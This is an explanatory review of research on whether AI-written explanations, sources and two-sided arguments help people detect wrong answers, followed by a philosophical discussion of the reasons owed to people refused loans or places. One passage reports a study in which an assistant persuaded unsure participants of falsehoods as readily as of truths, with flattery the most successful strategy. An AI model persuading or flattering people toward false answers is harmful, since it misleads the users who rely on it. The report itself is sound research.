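Because human readers are expensive, Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small language models as raters, and compared them with people in one experiment. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test judged answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with explanations and eight without. They were correct 83.6 per cent of the time without explanations and 80.9 per cent with them. There were at most 152 judgements of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The students also judged most answers correctly without explanations,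 so the explanations had little room to improve their accuracy.

Explanations helped the AI raters more, raising their accuracy from 55.0 per cent on bare answers to 84.8 per cent. But the raters reached 85.0 per cent on bare answers when they could write out their own reasoning first, so the explanations mainly saved them that work. Agreement between the AI raters and the students was about 0.5 on the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues describe this as high, but most statisticians would call it moderate. The paper's remaining results come from AI raters alone, and human readers might respond differently.

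### Better models and better wording

Zhu and colleagues tested whether explanations become more informative as models improve. They followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They report that accuracy rose greatly while the verifiability score changed little. Their detailed results are more favourable than this summary, because the score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first version and the released one in all eight combinations of model and question set.

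However, the rise came from the right answers, as raters in all eight combinations accepted more of those they would have rejected unaided. They also became less likely to keep rejecting a wrong answer once they had read the explanation for it.

The clearest case is preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the replies that people or other models prefer. On grade-school word problems, it raised acceptance of Tulu's right answers from 91 to 93 per cent and of its wrong answers from 21 to 29 per cent, so the ratio between the two fell from 4.4 to 3.3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smoother writing removed the cues by which raters had caught errors. That is plausible, but the ratio fell only on the grade-school problems and rose on the other three question sets for both models.

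They also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. On the same word problems, raters accepted 93 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers and 32 per cent of its wrong ones, a ratio of 2.9. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the figures were 97 and 83 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90 per cent of the competition problems and had the highest score on them. The seven do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

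This is not enough evidence to conclude that stronger models write more deceptive explanations. DeepSeek-V3 got only 4 per cent of the word problems wrong, so the figure for its wrong answers rests on few mistakes, and those are probably subtle and hard to spot under any explanation. A reader is still better off with DeepSeek-V3, although she loses the ability to catch the errors that remain. By the odds formula, roughly 96 per cent of its accepted answers would be right, against 91 per cent for the smaller model.

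Changing the wording alone did little to help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a professional style, or in simpler language, and every rewrite lowered the score on the grade-school problems. Expressing doubt only in the least confident replies didn't help much either, because models are often confident when they are wrong. It worked about as well as expressing doubt in every reply.

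Two methods did raise the score, both by bringing in information from outside the original explanation:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares the reply with other replies to the same question, then rewrites the explanation so that points of disagreement are visible. It raised the score for all three models tested on both sets of mathematics problems, by 0.02 to 0.08, but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. An error that every reply repeats would leave no disagreement to report.
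- **Oracle-rephrase** has a stronger model check each claim in the explanation and adds a note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify. It raised the score on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

The second result is less useful than it looks. Someone who has access to the stronger model could simply ask it the question.

### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Readers who cannot solve a problem but can follow some of the reasoning need the most help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates as such readers. Each participant judged eight AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

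The study had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw either the model's raw reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote both kinds of explanation afterwards, so they were not records of how the first model reached its answer.

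The paper gives precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Recall is therefore the acceptance rate for right answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the rate for wrong ones is

recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For one-sided explanations this is 75.0 × 43.8 ÷ 56.2 = 58.5 per cent. The other conditions work out as follows:

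| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 7.5 | 1.14 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 12.6 | 1.24 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 16.5 | 1.28 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 20.7 | 1.38 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 1.44 |

Acceptance rates that the paper reports directly differ from these by less than a point and a half.

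Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations, though persuasive, are "not informative". One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points but acceptance of right answers by 14, more than doubling the gap between the two. The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet the raw trace produced almost the same gap. The summary, like the two-sided explanation, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

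The figures also don't show that one-sided explanations are informative. Each condition produced about 200 judgements, 100 on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. The standard error of a gap is about 7 points, and that of the difference between two gaps is about 10. Chance could therefore produce even the largest improvement over the bare answer, which was 13 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made eight of the judgements and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Their experiment doesn't establish whether any of the four formats is better than showing the answer alone.

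The participants' sense of being helped was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. After each problem they said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written, and for only 57 per cent of the actual traces. Acceptance rates can again be calculated from the accuracy figures for the traces they found helpful and the traces they didn't. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 89 per cent of right answers and 84 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.06, so their acceptance was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53 per cent of right answers and 22 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.4. The comparison is rough, since someone who has just rejected an answer will naturally call its reasoning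 unhelpful.

The pattern was reversed for two-sided explanations. People who found them helpful accepted 73 per cent of right answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones. This is a reason to study the format further, though a model told to argue against an answer will always produce objections. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might have made, such as a wrong sign in a later step, but none had occurred. A reader who cannot do the integral may give those objections as much weight as a valid one.

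The best format also depends on how often the system is wrong. If readers kept the same acceptance rates but the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, their verdicts would be correct about 72 per cent of the time with one-sided explanations and 66 per cent with two-sided ones, because rejecting right answers would be the more common mistake. Accepting every answer would make them correct 90 per cent of the time. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong measures how well people detect errors, but it cannot show which format would serve them best with a system that is usually right.

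### Sources and contradictions

Readers may judge a response better if they can check it against something outside it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with responses from a fictional AI assistant. Half the responses were wrong. Some included an explanation, some included links to three sources, some included both, and some included neither. Participants were not told whether their answers were right.

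The questions were hard ones, chosen because fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. For many participants the wrong answer looked more plausible, so the ratio for bare answers was below 1:

| The response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
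| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Explanations again raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and again somewhat more for right ones. The gap between the two changed by 6 points, which could be due to chance, although the result was in the same direction in two separate experiments, which is suggestive. Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed much of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

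This is the best evidence so far that something a system adds to its answers can inform ordinary readers. However, the links were genuine and mostly accurate, whereas real systems sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say. Kim and colleagues also found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and several participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there. Among people shown a wrong answer with sources, 37 per cent of those who clicked got the question right, compared with 24 per cent of those who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Links that nobody opens can persuade in the same way as a confident tone, and fake links presumably would too.

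Contradictions were another useful cue. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make it about half. Participants accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. Most participants accepted even the Brazil answer, which they could have refuted with a simple division.

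None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers people would reject because of one. It also compared three questions with nine others, which may have differed in difficulty. If a developer trains a model to write consistently without making its answers more accurate, readers can no longer use contradictions to spot its errors.

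### Why the results differ

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) cites studies in which language models influenced people's political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters did. These results don't show whether the same systems are less persuasive when they argue for something false.

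In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. When they were unsure, the assistant could persuade them of a falsehood about as easily as the truth. Flattery was the strategy most often associated with success.

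Feedback made a difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and on a consistently inaccurate one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, which Jones and colleagues interpret as no real difference. Apparently, people who never learn the right answers can receive a series of wrong ones without becoming suspicious.

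This seems to conflict with *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, in which 320 people predicted from short records whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. They learned the true outcome after every prediction. Despite this feedback, neutral explanations raised reliance without making people's own predictions more accurate. Explanations in an extremely persuasive style did not raise reliance further, and mostly made people slower.

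The two results are compatible if people learn from feedback how reliable a source is, but not which of its answers are right. People can quickly see that an assistant is unreliable if it is wrong five times out of five. The AI in the prediction task was right about 70 per cent of the time, so people could at most learn from twenty rounds of feedback that it was fairly good. Only the record or the explanation could help them identify the wrong predictions.

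The explanations could not help much because the model had written them from the same records that participants could already see. An explanation can stress that a student studied for five hours a week and missed two classes, but it adds no further evidence about the student. A mathematical derivation, by contrast, contains intermediate results that a reader can check, and a link leads to evidence that isn't in the answer. As one would expect, explanations of predictions about people did worse than sources or worked solutions. Similarly, an eloquent account of a credit score is unlikely to show an applicant whether she is one of the exceptions.

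Readers' own knowledge probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' study gained nothing measurable from explanations of problems they could already judge. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they could not solve a problem were accurate 47 per cent of the time with the bare answer and 51 to 59 per cent with explanations. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with the bare answer, at 80 per cent, compared with 62 per cent with two-sided explanations. These groups are small, but it makes sense that explanations most help people who can follow them but would struggle to judge the answer alone.

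### A true answer with a bad argument

Suppose the model tells the chemistry reader that the pH is about 5.1 because dissolving any salt in water makes it slightly acidic. The answer is right, but the argument is bad, since table salt leaves water neutral and sodium acetate makes it alkaline. If she accepts the answer, the acceptance test counts this as a success. A better-informed reader might notice the mistake and reject the answer, which counts as a failure even though that reader judged the argument correctly.

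The result changes over a range of questions. The same argument supports the false claim that a solution of table salt is acidic, so readers whom it convinces will accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones, and the ratio of the two acceptance rates will approach 1. The test can therefore evaluate a kind of reason across a set of questions, but not a single argument. Like any success rate, its result depends on which cases are in the set.

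It also does not settle what the careful reader should do. She has found that the argument gives her no reason to believe 5.1, so she has only the model's general record to go on. The bad argument is a reason to believe that 5.1 is false only if bad arguments tend to accompany wrong answers, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, about 56 per cent of the answers whose traces participants found unhelpful were wrong, compared with 50 per cent of all the answers. For a textbook question on which the model is nearly always right, a bad argument might reasonably lower her confidence a little without changing her mind.

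### A sound argument that nobody can follow

A good derivation of the pH starts from a constant that measures how readily ammonium gives up hydrogen, its pKa, which is 9.25. For a 0.1-molar solution the calculation is

pH = ½ (9.25 + 1) ≈ 5.1.

Another reply might use 4.75, the constant for ammonia as a base, and get ½ (4.75 + 1) ≈ 2.9. A chemist sees at once which constant belongs in the formula, so the reasons are highly informative to a chemist. A reader without that knowledge sees two calculations of the same form, both with correct arithmetic. For her the ratio is 1, meaning the reasons don't help her tell which answer is right. How much an argument informs therefore depends partly on who reads it, even though its soundness does not.

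The extreme case is a sound argument that no human can follow, such as a proof with hundreds of thousands of steps. Mathematicians judging it by reading would accept a subtly flawed version just as often. If the proof is written in Lean, they can rely on Lean's proof checker instead, which is far more likely to accept a sound proof than a flawed one. If neither a person nor a program can check the argument, it gives people no more reason to believe the conclusion than the model's record already did, even if the argument is sound.

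Between these extremes, a reader can sometimes check part of an argument. If the reply names the constant it uses and links to a table of pKa values, the chemistry reader can confirm that the entry for ammonium is 9.25, not 4.75, but she would still have to trust the formula.

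## What reasons are owed to the person affected

Someone who asks a model for a chemical value can judge its stated reasons by whether they help her tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave no reasons, she could look the value up, and nobody would have wronged her. But a rejected loan applicant can't look up the correct decision, and the bank controls something she needs. Reasons may help her find a mistake, but many philosophers think the bank owes her reasons even if it made no mistake.

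### From an explanation to a justification

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her two recent defaults raised her score, and that without them it would have approved the loan. Suppose also that this is true. She now knows what tipped the decision, but the refusal depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The bank should refuse people who are too likely to default.
2. A score above 0.6 shows that a person is too likely to default.
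3. This applicant's score is 0.8.

The explanation describes how she came to have that score, so it concerns only the third premise. A justification also has to defend the first two and show that the second holds in her case.

Even the number in the second premise needs a defence. Suppose the bank gains *g* euros when a borrower repays and loses *l* euros when she defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, lending pays on average when (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × *l*, which means when

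*p* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

A bank that gains 100 euros from a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default should stop lending when the probability of default reaches 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 would suit only a bank that gained 1.5 times as much from a repayment as it lost on a default. A bank that wanted to protect borrowers from debts they couldn't repay would have to weigh different harms and might choose a different threshold.

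A true explanation can count against the decision it explains. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender telling a rejected applicant that it took her age into account. This helps her understand the refusal, but it is not a valid justification under anti-discrimination law. The lender would also have to explain how its use of age follows from an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire.

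Two imaginary conversations in Tajouri and colleagues show why it matters whether a norm fits the case. In one, a lender refuses an applicant because her debts exceed 45 per cent of her income, and cites a regulation against excessive debt. When she replies that she has just got a permanent job, the lender says it must apply the same standard to everybody. In the other, an applicant blames her defaults on a short illness, and the system concedes that its generalisation may not hold for her and offers a review. The first lender has defended its norm but hasn't explained why it should ignore the applicant's new job. It might have a good reason, such as that letting officers make exceptions would also let them play favourites, but it would need to say so.

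### Four kinds of reasons

Tajouri and colleagues sort explanations and justifications into four models, based mainly on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas distinguished several ways in which an action can be rational. People may respond to objective facts, follow shared norms, sincerely express their motives and values, or try to reach agreement through argument. The fourth model also draws on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument always addresses an audience, has to connect with what that audience already accepts, and is never binding in itself. Applied to the loan, the models look roughly like this:

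| Model | An explanation reports | A justification argues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the bank built the model and what raised the score | That the model meets accepted scientific standards |
| Norm-oriented | Which laws and policies the designers built in | That the refusal complies with norms the applicant accepts |
| Expressive | What the designers valued, such as caution over growth | That the applicant has the same values |
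| Communicative | Whatever she needs to ask about in order to understand | That the refusal is right, in an exchange where she can answer back |

Explanations and justifications can differ even within a row of the table. A norm-oriented explanation has to name the norms that actually shaped the system, whereas a norm-oriented justification may appeal to a norm that nobody had in mind when designing the system, as long as the decision complies with it.

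Tajouri and colleagues apply the models to Parcoursup, France's undergraduate admissions platform since 2018. Its predecessor drew lots among equally good candidates for some oversubscribed subjects, a practice that France's highest administrative court said had no legal basis. Under Parcoursup, universities set their own criteria, and some select by hand while others use local algorithms. Programme managers may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons within a short period and usually reply with standard text.

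Tajouri and colleagues judge that these reasons fail under all four models. The education ministry can describe a better matching algorithm, but applicants want to know which courses they should apply for. It can show that the platform is legal, but rejected applicants appeal to a different norm, that good students deserve a place on the course they choose. Parents complain of a dehumanised system in which everyone hides behind the algorithm, and applicants have almost no opportunity to argue their case.

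The stated reasons may also be untrue. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book in which the director of a master's programme in law says that selection is based on grades in practice, although the regulations reportedly forbid this. The platform for master's degrees then tells rejected candidates that their level was "satisfactory", while that of those admitted was "excellent".

Hiding the real criterion is a serious failure, because candidates cannot dispute a criterion they do not know about. It is harder to blame the universities for the disagreement about merit. If 300 excellent students apply for 100 places, a university must refuse 200 of them. A rejected student who believes that every excellent student deserves her first choice will not be satisfied by any honest reason, but her disappointment doesn't show that the rejection was unjustified.

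### Whether a justification has to convince

Perelman holds that an argument succeeds when it wins the audience's agreement, and Tajouri and colleagues judge justifications in much the same way. Yet they describe the reasons in their example of a justified loan refusal as ones that "a reasonable person could accept". That is a different standard, since an angry applicant may reject such reasons.

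If a justification had to convince its actual recipient, a stubborn applicant could make any refusal unjustified, while a bank with easily satisfied customers could justify almost anything. Perelman partly guarded against this by distinguishing arguments that persuade a particular audience from arguments addressed to all reasonable people. The computer scientists Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer instead require a justification to appeal to an external standard, such as a legal or ethical norm. A justification then doesn't depend on whether the recipient is convinced, but if the norm is a bad law, she can fairly ask why it should justify the decision.

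Public reason offers a standard between these two. Political philosophers such as John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas argued that a society whose members disagree deeply about religion and how to live must justify its rules with reasons that all citizens can reasonably accept. Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms. In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, he requires decisions to be "justifiable by common principles" and not to depend on controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. A lender who refused loans to gamblers on the grounds that gambling is a sin would fail this test, but one who showed that gamblers default more often would be relying on evidence that believers and unbelievers can both assess.

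On this standard, an applicant can't reasonably reject a rule merely because it works against her, since every rule for granting loans disappoints somebody. She would have a reasonable objection if another rule protected the bank about as well and was much less harmful to people like her. For instance, people with ten-year-old defaults could reasonably reject a rule that counts those defaults if counting them hardly improves the predictions.

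The standard's weak point is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and a bank judging its own reasons will usually approve of them. So the bank should treat an applicant's disagreement as possible evidence that a reason is bad, though not as a veto. Institutions can also seek agreement before anyone knows the outcome. Kolářová and Schmude describe a system for distributing donated food whose designers let the people affected choose its priorities, such as access to food or travel time. Those people then became more willing to accept its decisions, even when a donation went elsewhere.

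Public reason fits France's benefits agency better than it fits a bank, because citizens can demand that their state act on principles they share. Huang and Grote bring in public reason when they discuss public institutions. For a private company that filters job applications, they mention narrower concerns: how the company uses the output, whether it ignores protected attributes such as race, whether the model performs similarly for different groups, and whether it preserves privacy.

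### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation, which could exist whether or not any statute grants one. Her argument in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) has five premises:

1. A limit on decision-makers' discretion is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and has a tolerable cost.
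2. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy.
3. Opaque institutions threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

One argument that people have a right to explanation takes its first premise from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In this argument, a burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

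Informed self-advocacy, in the second premise, consists of people's abilities to influence the rules that govern them (representation), plan their conduct to satisfy those rules (agency), and get mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability). Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in institutions that give some people authority over others and that people cannot realistically avoid. A bank can qualify even though nobody is forced to apply for a loan, because access to credit strongly affects what people can do with their lives.

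The third premise does not depend on computers. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, never learns the charge against him, so he can neither obey the relevant law nor prove his innocence. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of K.'s problem in Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

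One objection to the fourth premise is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint on this evidence, without any explanation from the employers. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's place would not have known what the score meant or why using it might be objectionable. Her reply shows that most people need more than a fact like Behm's score, but an adviser or an independent auditor might sometimes serve them better than an explanation from the employer.

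The right has two parts. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which supports representation and accountability. A causal explanation describes what generally produces the results the rule rewards, which supports agency. From this, the applicant would learn what tends to make people repay, not how the network computed her score. Vredenburgh notes that a normative explanation is less demanding than a public justification. The bank has to state its reasons, but they needn't be good enough for every citizen to accept. If they are poor, the applicant at least knows which reasons to challenge.

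The fifth premise faces a dilemma because a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be intelligible only to experts. Tailoring explanations to each person might solve this but would be very expensive. Vredenburgh instead proposes a general description of the rules, with free expert help for those who need it. As evidence that the cost is tolerable, she points out that British guidance on workplace discipline already requires clear rules and records of the reasons for any action.

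Her main example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. (Vredenburgh counts 24, but a year has 26.) Suppose a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then claims benefits while earning nothing. The system assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to owe money for the months when she had no income. Once the worker knows this rule, she can see the error without reading the code or knowing anybody's motives.

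General rules are less helpful when the system is a neural network. Engineers can build a simpler model that usually gives the same outputs, and the bank can describe the simpler model's rules. But if the two models agree for 95 per cent of applicants, the rules give outcomes that differ from the network's for the other 5 per cent. The bank can identify these people by running both models, and will need to give them some other reason.

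### Objections to the right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) conclude that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject both a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason. According to a notice from MINT Research (2025), a group with which both philosophers are affiliated, they accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. Huang and Grote place them among critics who think the right demands far more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provides.

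Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, develops this objection along with two others. She assumes that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying difference-makers, factors without which it would not have happened. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The missing history may have made a difference because a loan history indicates responsible borrowing, or because it is associated with wealth. Someone who wants to know whether the refusal was fair needs to know which of these reasons lay behind the difference-maker.

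Taylor's first objection is that engineers may be unable to find reliable difference-makers in complex systems. Her second is that an automated system has no reasons to give. The company using the system may have reasons, but companies often keep them secret. Her third is that the right would require an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and many other fields, with far more scrutiny than anyone applied to actuaries or bank managers. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing why it does so.

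The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Vredenburgh asks for reasons from the institution, not the network. Kolářová and Schmude point out that people choose what a system should predict or optimise, even when it learns the rules for doing so from data. Perhaps nobody at the bank had a reason for the weight the network gives to loan history, but once the bank knows that this factor matters, it can defend using it or stop.

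Judging outcomes would reveal some injustices that no individual explanation could, such as one group being refused more often than another that would have repaid equally often. But the bank rarely learns who would have repaid after a refusal, and Aisha can't learn from good overall results that her debt figure is out of date. Taylor admits it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect people's autonomy. She also concedes that the difficulty of an overhaul is not in itself an objection, though it means the case for the right must be very strong.

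John Zerilli and colleagues raised a related worry that people may hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. A bank manager can't list the brain processes behind a refusal, and may be wrong about his own motives. Vredenburgh can answer that her right applies to human bureaucracies too, and she thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict. The worry has most force against a demand to understand the network's inner workings, and little against a demand that the bank state and defend its rule, since one could demand the same of the manager.

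Other critics accept that decision subjects are owed something but doubt that self-advocacy explains why. Huang and Grote list Grant, Behrends and Basl among those who think the claim needs a more basic foundation. A loan applicant who has decided never to borrow again and does not intend to appeal has little practical use for reasons, yet it still seems disrespectful to refuse her without any. Babic and colleagues suggest that offering a morally sensible reason can affirm a person's dignity even if it gives her nothing to act on. They also warn that institutions may use justifications merely to placate people and suppress criticism.

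### Using a model that nobody understands

If the bank owes the applicant a defence of its decision, it may be able to give one without understanding its own model. Babic and colleagues propose that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials and credible regulators support it, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

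Babic and colleagues also draw a comparison with appeal courts. An American appeal judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the stated reasons are legally sound. She does not investigate whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, secretly favoured the police. Babic and colleagues think a person subject to a decision similarly has a right to normative reasons, meaning reasons that make the decision right, but no general right to know what caused it. They want people rather than software to work out these reasons, because a model can learn what most people approve of without learning what is right. They would require justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce goods and make them available on request in some other cases, but would not expect them for each trade by a financial algorithm.

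Babic and colleagues illustrate this with Tom, a Black patient who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, while the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and healthy. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify. They consider the defence that it came from a random draw, which might be a fair procedure, but a fair draw would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. A hospital could more plausibly argue that sicker patients need kidneys sooner, but it would then have to consider who is likely to benefit from a transplant.

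The proposal separates justification from causes a little too sharply. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. By the same reasoning, it matters whether a credit model penalises people for their race, however good the bank's stated reasons are.

The proposal's own example of a flu outbreak supports the same conclusion. A hospital treats the sickest patients first, and is four times as likely to refuse Black patients as white patients. This rule may still justify the refusals if white patients really are sicker, but not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out which is true, but it can do so by comparing scores with examinations, without following the model's computation. The proposal is therefore sound if justifying a model includes testing what its outputs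 depend on.

### The model as a whole or the particular decision

Huang and Grote use the word "justification" only for the case for a model as a whole. They divide that case into an epistemic part, which is that the model is reliable, and a moral part, which is that its use is fair and legitimate. Experts have to show both, since applicants cannot be expected to evaluate a model's statistics. Applicants are entitled to assurance that competent people have shown both. This assurance might come in a model card, a short document that describes a model's performance and the value judgements in its design.

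Some faults appear only at this level. If a hospital uses predicted health costs to measure health needs, it will underrate the needs of people who are ill but have received little care. A patient might examine her own record and find every entry correct.

Huang and Grote acknowledge that Dishaw takes the opposing view, that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. This view is attractive because accuracy figures explain why the bank uses its model, but not why it refused a particular applicant. The bank's case for the model is the same for all ten applicants who scored 0.8, including the two who would have repaid.

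Part of this dispute is about words, because Huang and Grote also care about errors in individual cases and discuss them as a matter of contestability. But under their division, the developers and the bank must show that the model is reliable, while the applicant must detect any error in her own case. If Dishaw is right, the bank owes her a reason for refusing her before she has found anything wrong with the decision.

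The bank can provide such a reason without describing the network. It can state the rule and its purpose, show her the record it used, and tell her that it knows of nothing relevant that sets her apart from others with the same score. Each of these is a claim about her that she can dispute. Aisha could point out that the record is wrong, and the applicant whose defaults came from an illness could tell the bank about the illness, which sets her apart.

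The two applicants who would have repaid may have no such fact to offer. In that case, the bank can honestly tell them only that it could not distinguish them from the other eight. The strength of this reason depends partly on what the bank could easily have found out. A bank that asked what caused the defaults and learned nothing useful has a better reason than one that never asked.

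## What counts as good ground for a challenge

Once the bank has told an applicant its rule and shown her the record it used, she can point to whatever she thinks is wrong. She also needs evidence, since anyone who wants a loan could claim there was a mistake. How much evidence she needs depends on whether she is asking the bank to review the refusal or reverse it.

### Broad and narrow definitions

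In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) define contestable AI broadly, as systems open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lives. People can ask an official to review a decision, but they can also intervene earlier, while developers are still choosing the data and the goal. The researchers review the literature and collect features that such a system might have. For example, a second automated system from outside the organisation could check each decision and send disagreements to a human. On this definition, a bank makes its lending more contestable if it lets consumer groups argue about the threshold before launch, even if no applicant ever appeals.

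Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving the person concerned information that supports a demand to revoke the decision. They count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. The information need not be an explanation. An applicant could use the fact that the model was very uncertain about her, even though this doesn't explain the refusal. To keep the problem simple, Huang and Grote assume that no human has the final say. Otherwise the applicant would also have to find out what an official did with the model's output.

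The narrow definition is more useful for deciding what the bank should send Aisha after refusing her mortgage. But contestability requires a forum and a remedy as well as information. Aisha may have a statement proving that her debts are smaller than the bank thinks, and still fail to get the refusal overturned because the only person who answers her letters cannot change the decision. Alfrink and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to reverse a decision and access to more information than the system gave them.

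### Changing the decision or changing the person

An applicant who is refused a loan may be able to get it through either recourse or contestation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what has to change. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not currently repay the loan, and wants to change both that fact and the decision. An applicant who contests the refusal believes that she would already repay, and wants only the decision to change.

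People who want to contest a decision need different information from people who want a better result next time. A rejected job applicant can't act on "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger", but it may be excellent evidence of age discrimination. Learning that one more internship would have got them an interview is useful advice, but it doesn't usually suggest that the employer made a mistake.

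Huang and Grote describe the value and limits of recourse. People can plan their lives better if they know how to avoid an unfavourable decision next time. However, a statement of what would have to be different does not explain how to achieve it, and it may ignore how one change causes others, as when a higher income also increases someone's savings. Such advice also gives lenders and employers some power to steer people's behaviour.

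### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the bank should review the case. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability uses the triggering standard.

A warning sign can justify reviewing a decision without justifying its reversal. Suppose a bank has refused loans to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a certain warning sign appears in 60 of the wrong refusals and 180 of the 900 right ones. Reversing all 240 refusals with the sign would lead the bank to make three bad loans for every good one. But if it reviewed those cases carefully, it could find 60 of its 100 mistakes while checking less than a quarter of the files.

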